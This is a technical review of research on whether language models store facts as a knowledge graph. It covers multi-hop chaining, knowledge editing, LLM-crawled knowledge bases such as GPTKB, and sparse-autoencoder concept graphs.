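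The logit lens can miss information encoded in another format, so the absence of a name isn't conclusive. But Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second method of reading hidden states, and they report interventions that support the distinction. Their results fit the correlation view for some questions and the graph view for others. For example, a model could narrow down a director's birth year without identifying the director, because a film's title probably carries information about when the film came out.

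### Longer chains in the wrong order

If a model follows links one at a time, the first bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the final answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. To read a hidden state, they inserted it into a prompt for describing an entity and checked which entity the model's output described.

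Both models often recalled all the facts a question needed but failed to combine them. Among questions for which it got every single fact right, Llama 3 8B failed 41% of those with two hops and 59% of those with three and four. By the same measure, GPT-J failed 56% with two hops, 73% with three and 81% with four.

For the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable. The first bridge entity was read at the last token of the subject's name, and the answer at the last token of the question:

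| Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected, but on four-hop questions the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers from the wording of the question while it is still working through the chain, and that later attention layers select among them. This seems plausible, since a question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers.

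The result is less clear for GPT-J. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge entity at 5.4, but there were only 42 such questions. These averages also don't show whether a model used the early answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the model's activity with activity computed from a corrupted subject name. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than disrupting them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on early guesses, and the inversion doesn't show that the stronger Llama 3 8B skips the chain.

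### How training affects chaining

Studies of pretrained models can't establish whether a model has already read the answer to a two-hop question. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer and a friend. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies that stated single facts. The models answered up to 97% of single-hop questions correctly, but almost no two-hop questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

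The researchers next divided the people into two groups. For the exposed group, they added pretraining text that combined two facts, either naming the friend or leaving the name out. For the held-out group, the text stated only single facts. They fine-tuned each model on two-hop questions about some of the exposed people, then tested it on the rest and on the held-out group:

| Text added about the exposed group | Two-hop accuracy, exposed | Two-hop accuracy, held-out |
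|---|---|---|
| Single facts, written as triples | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Combined facts that name the friend | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Combined facts that leave out the friend | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| The same, written as triples | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds, in sentences and triples | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Naming the friend probably didn't help because the model could then predict the birthday from the friend's name, which is a single-hop task. When the name was left out, the model had to predict the birthday from "Zinedine's closest friend". Karmim and colleagues tried nine kinds of text, and none helped with the held-out group. A Llama-style model gave similar results.

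Even the 0.76 may overstate how well the model could chain facts. Fine-tuning left out the exposed people used in the test, but pretraining had included combined facts about them, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. Three-hop accuracy never exceeded 0.02. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations specific to each person, not a reusable way of combining facts.

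Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more specific condition and a likely cause. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. The training also included two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only as single facts. They then tested new combinations. The table compares the ordinary model with one that runs the same layers twice:

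| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in chains | Used in chains | Perfect | 1.00 |
| Only seen alone | Used in chains | Improved late in training | 0.97 |
| Used in chains | Only seen alone | Near chance | 0.97 |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance | 0.84 |

The ordinary model failed when the second fact had never been part of a chain, even though it had learned that fact. The Dallas question shows why. Suppose the model has learned that Austin is the capital of Texas only as a single fact. Its lower layers turn "Texas" and "capital" into a vector for Austin, and its upper layers only have to turn that vector into the word "Austin". For the Dallas question, the lower layers produce a vector for Texas. The upper layers would then have to look up its capital, but training never required them to store it.

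Several experiments support this explanation. In the ordinary model, the first hop worked. The bridge entity was readable by the fifth layer, and late in training the model usually still gave the right answer when Zhang and colleagues replaced that entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact. For single facts, a linear map could closely approximate everything from the fifth layer onwards, as we would expect if those layers only converted an existing answer into a word. The fit was much worse for two-hop questions.

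The looped model shares weights between its bottom four layers and its top four, so a fact learned in the lower layers is available again for the second hop. On two-hop questions in natural language, looped models scored 0.62 to 0.79 in the two conditions where the ordinary model failed. Neither condition gave the model new facts about how to combine the untested pairs, so the links must already have been learnable from single statements. The ordinary model lacked access to them in the right layers.

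This also explains Karmim and colleagues' results, since no fact about the held-out group had been the second step of a chain. Large models are trained on far more varied text, in which common facts presumably appear in many combinations. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could replace their combined sentences.

### What should change after an edit

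Editing tests whether different answers depend on the same stored link. In the Dallas question, either of two links can be edited. If an edit to the first link moves Dallas to Georgia, the capital of the state containing Dallas should become Atlanta. If an edit to the second link makes Houston the capital of Texas, the answer should become Houston.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that changes or adds a fact from Wikidata and asks about facts up to two links away. It also checks whether logical consequences follow, such as a new sibling relationship holding in reverse, and whether unrelated facts about the subject survive. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that depended on facts the model had known beforehand.

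They tested three methods that change a model's weights. ROME, by Meng and others, edits one association in an MLP layer, MEMIT extends this to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to compute the edit. For GPT-2, the accuracies in percent were:

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with an edited first link | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Chain with an edited second link | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
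| Logical consequences | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Other facts about the subject preserved | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row shows that the models got most of the facts that should have stayed the same wrong after the edits. In a knowledge graph, changing Prince's siblings couldn't affect who his mother was. When Cohen and colleagues examined failures in three models, fewer than a third were cases in which the model gave the old answer. More often it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or avoided answering.

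The logical tests are the weakest evidence against a graph, because a graph that stores "sibling" as a separate triple in each direction would also need two edits, unless it had a rule that derived one triple from the other. The two chain tests are fairer because a graph needs no extra rules to pass them.

Models did much better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that". GPT-3 then averaged 78% to 90% on the benchmark's three sets of facts. For LLaMA 7B, this method beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The models could evidently combine a new fact with what they had already learned, so many failures after weight edits must come from the way the edit changed the model. Success with a prompt still doesn't show that the weights hold one shared record of the old fact, because the prompt overrides the old fact without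 changing how the weights store it.

### Newer results on editing

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured five editing methods on RippleEdits using GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. But 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. An edit that spread indiscriminately to nearby facts could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The scores aren't comparable with the original RippleEdits scores because the researchers used different measures, and they were also arguing for their own method.

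They also found that edits did more damage where the unrelated facts lay close together in the model's internal space. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) used the overlap between facts' representations to predict which ones an edit would disturb, and did so better than an earlier method based on gradients. In a graph, facts affect each other only through links, so closeness alone would not cause these side effects. Both the lookup and the geometric accounts involve shared or overlapping storage, which would cause them.

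*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that correct answers turned wrong even five links away from an updated fact. These long-range errors were more persistent in larger models, whereas Cohen and colleagues had found that ROME worked better in larger models. The two studies measured different things, so a larger model might be better at updating the facts that follow from an edit and still make more errors on distant facts.

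Results that separate the two kinds of chain are harder to interpret. *SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method of the same name and compares it with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on 100 edits to well-known facts. AlphaEdit is designed to protect facts that an edit shouldn't affect. When the edit changed the first link, SUIT scored 50%, AlphaEdit 48% and MEMIT 26%. When it changed the second link, all three scored zero.

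Zhang and colleagues' explanation would predict this gap. An edit to the capital of Texas changes what the model looks up when it reads "Texas", but on the Dallas question the model may produce a vector for Texas only after it has passed the edited layer. However, Cohen and colleagues found no such gap for ROME on GPT-2, and the number of usable tests can be small. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also followed the original protocol on 100 popular edits, but only 18 to 99 passed the initial check, depending on the model and method, so it draws no firm conclusion about related facts. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) report in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that AlphaEdit's advantage over other methods doesn't carry over evenly to newer model families, so the choice of model may matter too.

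### Whether a model reuses a structure for new tasks

Chaining and editing test particular links. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether a trained model builds on the structure behind its original training data when it learns a new task from a few examples.

A counter that moves along a line of five positions illustrates their method, the inductive bias probe. The counter starts at position 1, and the training text consists of its moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave it at position 2, while "right, right" leaves it at position 3. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences and see which labels it gives to new ones. They repeat this 100 times with different labels. A model that keeps track of the position should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label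 every time, even if it has seen a label for only one of them.

Two scores summarise the results. With the second subtracted from 1, they are based on:

P(same label | same position) and P(same label | different positions)

On the rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model's labels are uninformative. A transformer trained on the moves scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

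The main example comes from physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different and meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Another model, which received the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data.

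A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the model may not have been able to learn that mass from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's motion, and that model also failed to recover the law.

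Results from the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn to group together situations that allow the same next tokens. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves about 90% of the time. But on the probe, it was no better than a transformer with no training on the game at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. It tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is enough to predict a legal move, and next-token prediction doesn't directly reward anything more.

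These were small models trained on one kind of data, so the results may not hold for a language model's facts about countries, but a similar test would be straightforward. One could give each country a random label, fine-tune a model on a few labelled cities from each, and check whether it gives the same label to that country's other cities. To rule out geographical closeness as the explanation, some of the test cities should be nearer to a foreign city than to any labelled city in their own country.

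### Missing links and links that a model can't follow

If a model gets both single facts right but fails the two-hop question in a single pass, that is weak evidence against a stored graph, because the links may be in place while the model has too few usable steps to follow them. In Zhang and colleagues' looped model, the same single facts can support chains once the model can look them up twice. Writing out the intermediate answer also allows a second lookup, and the smaller gap for o4-mini is consistent with this.

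A model that gets the right answer without going through the bridge entity, Texas, could still have a graph, because the graph could link Dallas to Austin directly as well as through Texas. But if the model were edited to make Houston the capital of Texas, the direct link would still lead to Austin, and the model would give different answers depending on which route it used.

The damage to unrelated facts counts more heavily against a graph of separate, labelled links. If editing the model's answer about Prince's siblings also changes its answer about his mother, that suggests the model stores the two facts in overlapping weights. Still, the edit may be too crude. Someone who overwrote the wrong part of a database file could corrupt other triples, and we wouldn't conclude that the database had never contained them. The failures on the inductive bias probe are harder to explain this way, because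 the probe involves neither edits to individual facts nor long chains, and the models still didn't extend new labels according to the underlying structure.

Combining an edit with chain of thought would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could edit the model to make Houston the capital of Texas, then ask the Dallas question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with the intermediate steps written out. If the model answered "Austin" immediately but reached "Houston" by writing out the step through Texas, it would be able to use the edited link, and only the single-pass route would have failed. If it answered "Houston" when asked about Texas directly, but wrote that Dallas is in Texas and still concluded that the capital was Austin, the two questions would depend on separate records of what should be one fact.

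## Building a knowledge graph by questioning a model

A model that can't chain facts in a single pass may still answer a question about each fact correctly. Someone who only wants the facts can ask for one link at a time, record each answer as a triple, and use ordinary software to chain the triples. Researchers have done this with several OpenAI models and built knowledge graphs of up to about 100 million triples. These graphs are useful, but they are only limited evidence of how the models store facts.

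### From filling in blanks to crawling

In 2019, Petroni and others proposed treating language models as knowledge bases. Their LAMA benchmark tested models on about 50,000 facts from existing triples and question–answer sets, rewritten as statements with a blank, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". A model may give a wrong answer only because of how the statement is worded, so its score is a lower bound on what it has learned. A fixed list of questions also can't reveal knowledge that its designers didn't think to ask about.

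Cohen, Geva and others tried to avoid that limit in 2023 with a method called LMCRAWL. It starts from one entity, prompts the model for the entity's relations, and then prompts it for the objects of each relation, using several paraphrases. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that LMCRAWL produced only about 70 triples per starting entity within two steps.

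### The GPTKB procedure

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, made crawling cheap enough for millions of entities by asking for everything about an entity at once. Their procedure, GPTKB, has five steps:

1. Choose a seed entity. They used Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who had written about interlinked knowledge in 1945.
2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about the entity, as triples. At least one triple must give the entity's type.
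3. Ask the model which of the objects are named entities, such as people, organisations and works of art, rather than dates, numbers or phrases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new entity, finishing each round before starting the next.
5. Merge relations that mean the same thing, and do the same for classes.

The prompt suggests 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, because without this guidance the number varied too little between subjects. It also includes an instruction to return an empty list for unknown subjects. Step 3 keeps the crawl on topic, since early versions also collected translations and facts about words.

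The table shows how two rounds might go. MIT and Everett, Bush's birthplace, came up in the real first round, and the other triples are illustrations.

| Round | Triple | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT) | Ask about MIT in round 2 |
| 1 | (Vannevar Bush, birthPlace, Everett) | Ask about Everett in round 2 |
| 1 | (Vannevar Bush, birthYear, 1890) | Keep the triple but don't follow it |
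| 2 | (MIT, locatedIn, Cambridge) | Ask about Cambridge in round 3 |
| 2 | (MIT, founded, 1861) | Keep the triple but don't follow it |
| 2 | (Everett, isLocatedIn, Massachusetts) | Ask about Massachusetts in round 3 |

After two rounds, the graph links Bush to Massachusetts through Everett, although no single answer mentioned both. The choice of seed hardly matters because general knowledge is densely connected. The real crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.

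The example also has two names for one relation, "locatedIn" and "isLocatedIn". To merge such pairs, the researchers compare each relation's name with the names of all the more frequent relations. They merge it into the most similar one if the similarity of the two names' embeddings exceeds a threshold:

t = 1.4 × log(f) / log(f_max), kept between 0.75 and 0.95

Here f is how often the relation occurs and f_max is the count for the most frequent relation. If f_max is 3 million, the threshold is 0.75 for a relation that occurs 10 times, 0.86 for 10,000 times and 0.95 for 100,000 times, so rarer relations merge more easily. In the first run, merging reduced 788,000 relation names to 567,000 and 103,000 classes to 4,715.

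Merging relations by name can lose the direction of a link. In a later graph, Ghosh and colleagues found that the procedure had combined "founder" with "founder of", which point in opposite directions. The software that cleaned up the model's answers introduced this error, and the original answers may have had both relations right.

### Three runs and their cost

Three large runs have used this approach. The first used GPT-4o-mini. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) produced the newest graph, using GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. Nobody appears to have published a run of this size on a model released in 2026.

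| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Triples rated true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Triples rated false | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

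None of these numbers measures a model's total knowledge. The researchers stopped the first two crawls after ten rounds, with entities still left to ask about. GPT-4o-mini returned an empty list for about half of the 5.8 million entities in its crawl.

GPTKB 2.0 is smaller partly because it handles names differently. The earlier graphs identified an entity mainly by its name, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* became one node, and two names for the same region could become two nodes. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a short description. When a name comes up, a model uses the triple it came from to check whether it refers to one of up to five similar entities already in the graph. A version that relied on names alone had 365 eurozone members, compared with 30 in GPTKB 2.0 and 21 in reality.

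Accuracy rose from 31% in the first run to 75.5% in v1.5 and 92.8% in GPTKB 2.0, but the three figures aren't comparable. In the first run, another 61% of triples counted as plausible, meaning that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For GPTKB 2.0, the automated judge could search the web itself and was given each subject's description. The description helps a lot, since nobody can check who directed "Munich" without knowing that it is a film. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a paper on the graph's web interface, reports that without the description, the share of triples judged true fell to 80% and the share judged false rose to 7.7%. The 80% figure is the fairer comparison with v1.5, though the judging methods still differed.

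Accuracy depends on the model. On samples of about 20,000 entities, web searches confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's. Accuracy also depends on how many triples a model gives. In a small comparison for GPTKB 2.0, 86.5% of the triples from the tiny GPT-5-nano were true, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5-nano typically gave 8 triples per entity while GPT-5.1 gave 47.

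### Errors in GPTKB v1.5

Ghosh and colleagues audited the GPT-4.1 graph in the most detail. They sampled 100 triples from each round of the crawl after the first, searched the web for each subject and object together, and gave the top five results to Llama 3.1 70B, which rated the triple true, plausible or false. Llama rated 75% of the triples true overall. The graph's builders checked 100 triples by hand and also found 75% correct.

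The audit contrasts this with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge and reasoning, and concludes that benchmarks overstate the model's factual accuracy. But the two scores measure different things. MMLU is multiple-choice, which Calderon and colleagues found makes recall much easier, and it doesn't require a model to list everything it can say about an obscure village.

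Accuracy did not fall noticeably in later rounds, even though fewer of the entities there had an entry in Wikidata. It varied somewhat by subject, from 76% for locations to 68% for sports. The researchers also collected 50 triples that they could not verify by hand:

- 32 had a real subject but the wrong object, usually something related to the right one. One triple made William McKinley, a president who died in 1901, the current representative of an Ohio congressional district.
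- 9 had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent.
- 9 had a dubious relation, probably because of the merging step. In one, a television series had the "method" tt0078588, which is its number in an online film database.

We would expect these wrong objects if the model often recalls something close to a fact rather than the exact fact. Both the correlation view and a geometric memory in which related entities lie close together predict such errors, so the errors don't help us choose between the two.

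The graph was also inconsistent. Spouse and sibling relations are symmetric, but only 16% of spouse triples and 23% of sibling triples had a counterpart in the other direction. To check whether the crawl had missed the others, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly about 100 of the missing spouse triples. It gave the right name 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made up an answer the other 78% of the time.

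They conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric. The test doesn't show this, because the model had to recall a person's name when given their less famous spouse, and models have trouble with this kind of reverse question in other experiments. A model could know that marriage is symmetric and still fail to recall the name. Some of the marriages may also be made up, since GPT-4o-mini invented a spouse for the cartoonist Jorge Cham in the first run.

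Other inconsistencies concern which entity a name refers to. At least 2% of the entities in v1.5 were duplicates under another name. The first run had five separate nodes for the river Elbe, three with a length of 1,094 km and two with 1,091 km. More than 4,000 family triples mixed fiction and reality. For example, the crawl reached Eliza Hamilton as a character in the musical *Hamilton*, then queried the model with only her name and got facts about the historical person.

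### How much the graph changes from run to run

Repeating a full crawl would be expensive, and nobody has done it. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) instead ran small crawls on three topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in Germany's DAX 40 share index. It crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, using the same prompts and a temperature of 0, the setting with the least randomness.

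All 30 crawls ended on their own when no new entities came up. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and found 1,670 entities on average. But with prompts in Italian, German or French, the crawl was still running after 96 hours because the model kept producing new variants of old entities, such as "the government of Elam" followed by "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Crawls of gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B ended, while those of Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B did not. The Llama 4 Scout crawl had found 440,000 entities when the researchers stopped it, but most were hallucinated or off topic, so a larger graph doesn't necessarily mean that the model has more knowledge.

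They compared two runs by dividing the number of entities the runs shared by the number of distinct entities across both. If one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and the other finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one exact name out of four, so the overlap is 0.25. A looser measure counts two names as a match if their embeddings are nearly identical. On that measure, two of the first run's three entities (67%) and both of the second's (100%) have a match, for an average of 83%.

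The results for the entities in the Babylon crawls were:

| What changed between runs | Variation in number of entities | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed entity | 10% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature of 1 | 8% | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 43% | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language, translated into English | 90% | 0.06 | 28% |

The second column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average. The row for models includes only models whose crawls ended. Noisy translations lowered the overlap between languages.

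Giordano and Razniewski describe the method as highly robust to the seed and to randomness. This is true in the sense that changing either one adds nothing to the differences between runs with identical settings, but those differences are large. For two runs of the same size, an overlap of 0.33 means that each contains only about half of the other's entities.

Part of this instability comes from crawling itself. The researchers examined 20 entities that appeared in one run but not in another, and found that they were missing mainly because the second run had missed the entity leading to them, so one omitted triple can remove a whole branch of the graph. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had seven triples in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight.

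The number of triples a model produces about an entity also varies between runs. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, it produced about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32.

Well-known entities were more stable. In the Babylon crawls, the exact overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements in Wikidata, compared with 0.22 for entities that weren't in Wikidata. Giordano and Razniewski also improved stability by keeping only what three runs had in common, which raised close matches between such sets from 58% to 75%. But they didn't check accuracy, and a model can make the same mistake in every run.

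### What such a graph is good for

A crawled graph lets researchers count things they could not find out by asking the model directly. In v1.5, for example, the number of recorded deaths falls sharply during 2024, to fewer than 20 in June and each month after. This fits OpenAI's stated cutoff of 1 June 2024 for the model's training data.

Other counts are easier to misread, because the graph shows what a model tends to mention when asked for facts, which isn't always the same as what it has learned. When asked directly, ChatGPT said it would know about more males than females. Ghosh and colleagues call this false because v1.5 has 1.16 female entries for every male one. But only about 22% of the people in the graph have a stated gender, so the model may mention gender more often for women. The first run supports this explanation. Male first names were more common in it than female ones, but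 almost twice as many women as men had a stated gender.

These graphs could also help people extend existing knowledge bases, as Razniewski, Yates and colleagues suggested in 2021. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% weren't in Wikidata, and web searches confirmed that about nine in ten of those exist. The first run cost about $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with an earlier estimate of $0.01 to $0.15 for other automated methods and $2 to $6 for manual work. But the triples come without references, so someone still has to check them, and the $0.0001 doesn't include the cost of checking.

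In their first paper, Hu and colleagues say that "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base". Because the graph contains false and inconsistent statements, they also place it in the least demanding category of knowledge from *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024). *Epistemic Twins* (2026) calls such graphs symbolic approximations of a model, which seems about right if it means that they approximate the model's answers.

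### Why the answers don't show how a model stores facts

A crawled graph gets its form from the crawling procedure. The prompt specifies triples, and the software restricts the model's output to that format, so the procedure would produce a graph from any system that can answer questions about entities. Earlier projects such as NELL and ReVerb each extracted more than ten million triples from ordinary text, which is not itself a knowledge graph.

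The procedure also supplies much of the structure that a stored graph would need. In GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 supplied the facts, but a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether two names meant the same entity, and ordinary software tracked the identifiers. Hidden states can distinguish the month of May from the verb, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they say these steps are necessary because language models "natively possess no representation of entities". Still, the nodes in the finished graph aren't evidence that the model contains the same nodes.

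The problem is clearest with chaining, or combining facts, which is one of the five tests of a usable graph. Karmim and colleagues' small models could recall single facts about invented people but almost never combine two of them. A crawl of such a model would record who Zinedine's closest friend is, and then the friend's birthday. The resulting graph would pass the chaining test because anyone could use it to find the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend, even though the model itself couldn't answer that question.

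A crawl also doesn't change anything inside the model, so it can't show which stored information an answer depends on. Researchers could edit one fact in a model and see which triples change, but they would need many crawls before and after the edit, because two crawls of an unedited model already differ in about half their entities.

The flaws in these graphs are equally weak evidence that a model has no graph. Two of ten crawls of GPT-4.1-mini recorded seven triples about the Celestial Bull and the other eight recorded none, so the model could evidently supply facts that most of the crawls missed. A triple may be missing because the model never learned the fact, because it couldn't recall the fact when asked about that particular entity, or because the crawl never reached the right question.

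## Building a concept graph from a model's internal features

Researchers can take the nodes of a graph from a model's hidden states instead of crawling its answers. They split each state into parts that correspond to recognisable concepts, then look for links between those concepts. Most methods for finding links measure which concepts are active together, so it is again hard to tell a relation from a correlation.

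### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

A single number in a hidden state often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the whole hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. One public set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features per layer, about seven times as many as there are numbers in a hidden state.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the training objective as minimising

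‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where z = ReLU(xE)

Here x is the hidden state, the matrix E computes an activation for each feature, and each row of D is one feature's direction, with length 1. The first term is the error in rebuilding x from the features. The penalty R grows with the number or size of the activations, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and an SAE has three features, "bird" (1, 0), "active at night" (0, 1) and "owl" (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) exactly as either 1.2 times "bird" plus 1.6 times "active at night", or 2 times "owl". If R adds up the activations, the penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours using "owl" alone. This is efficient, but it leaves "bird" inactive even though an owl is a bird.

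An SAE learns its features without being given a list of concepts. People or language models label the features afterwards, based on the passages that activate them most, and the labels can be wrong. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the groups of features active in prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as about Scotland.

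A transcoder has a similar design but a different target. An SAE rebuilds the hidden state it receives, whereas a transcoder receives a hidden state and predicts what the model will add to it next:

t = ReLU(Rx), predicted update = Wt

Each unit k has a read vector rₖ, a row of R, and a write vector wₖ, a column of W. These resemble the keys and values of an MLP layer, but training keeps most units inactive on any one token. An SAE feature describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder unit approximates a step from one state to the next.

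### Where the links come from

The SAE objective has no term for how features relate to each other. A trained SAE might have features for Paris and France without any link between them, so researchers have to get the links elsewhere.

One source of links between concepts is how often their features are active together. If "owl" is active in 20 sentences, "bird" in 60 and both in 18, their Jaccard similarity is 18/(20 + 60 − 18), or 0.29. Jaccard similarity is symmetric, but conditional probabilities can differ by direction. "Bird" is active in 90% of the "owl" sentences, while "owl" is active in only 30% of the "bird" sentences, which suggests that "owl" is the narrower concept. Both measures are still calculated from co-occurrence counts, with features in place of words.

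Researchers can also link features whose directions are similar. Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with four measures of joint activity, using three features each for colours, days and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. A good measure would link features within each concept and separate the three concepts. Similarity of direction and Pearson correlation between activations both failed, while conditional probability and a statistical model of direct interactions between features worked well. The test used only nine features, but Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, also found similarity of direction less useful on its own for linking features in different layers.

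The remaining source is the effect of one feature on another in a later layer. Researchers measure this by setting the first feature to zero, leaving everything else as it was, and observing how much the second changes. Doing this for a whole model takes a lot of computation. The graph that Balcells and colleagues built for GPT-2 small has about 300,000 features and billions of possible links between neighbouring layers, so they computed correlations over 10 million tokens instead.

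Many of the strongest links joined near-copies, such as a feature for panic that recurred in each of the first six layers. Other links resembled logic gates. For example, a feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two earlier features for Baltic places were. But when Balcells and colleagues checked some links by ablation, a link's correlation was only weakly related to its causal effect.

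| Source of the link | Direction | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active together | None, unless conditional | Correlation |
| Similar directions | None | Resemblance between vectors |
| Transcoder weights | Earlier to later layer | Approximate mechanism |
| Change after an ablation | Earlier to later layer | Causal effect |

A causal link of this kind shows that one feature raises or lowers another while the model processes some text, but it still doesn't specify the relation between the two concepts, as a triple would. A feature for Paris might raise a feature for France because Paris is the capital, because it is a French city, or because the next word is likely to be "France".

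### A graph from a biology textbook

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve combine co-activation with a transcoder and then label the links. They ran the textbook *Concepts of Biology* through a Gemma model, with SAEs of about 65,000 features each at layers 20 and 21. They used a transcoder with about 16,000 units for the step between the two layers.

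They first remove features that have little to do with biology, such as those for punctuation, by comparing each feature's activity in the biology book with its activity in textbooks on world history and geology. For each of the 30,000 most promising features, an automated judge then checks whether the labelled concept is visible in the sentences that activate the feature, whether it belongs to biology, and whether it fits the biology text better than the other books.

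The co-occurrence graph links the surviving features within a layer. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. Winnicki and colleagues compute the Jaccard similarity of each pair and keep the strongest links. They repeat this for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters.

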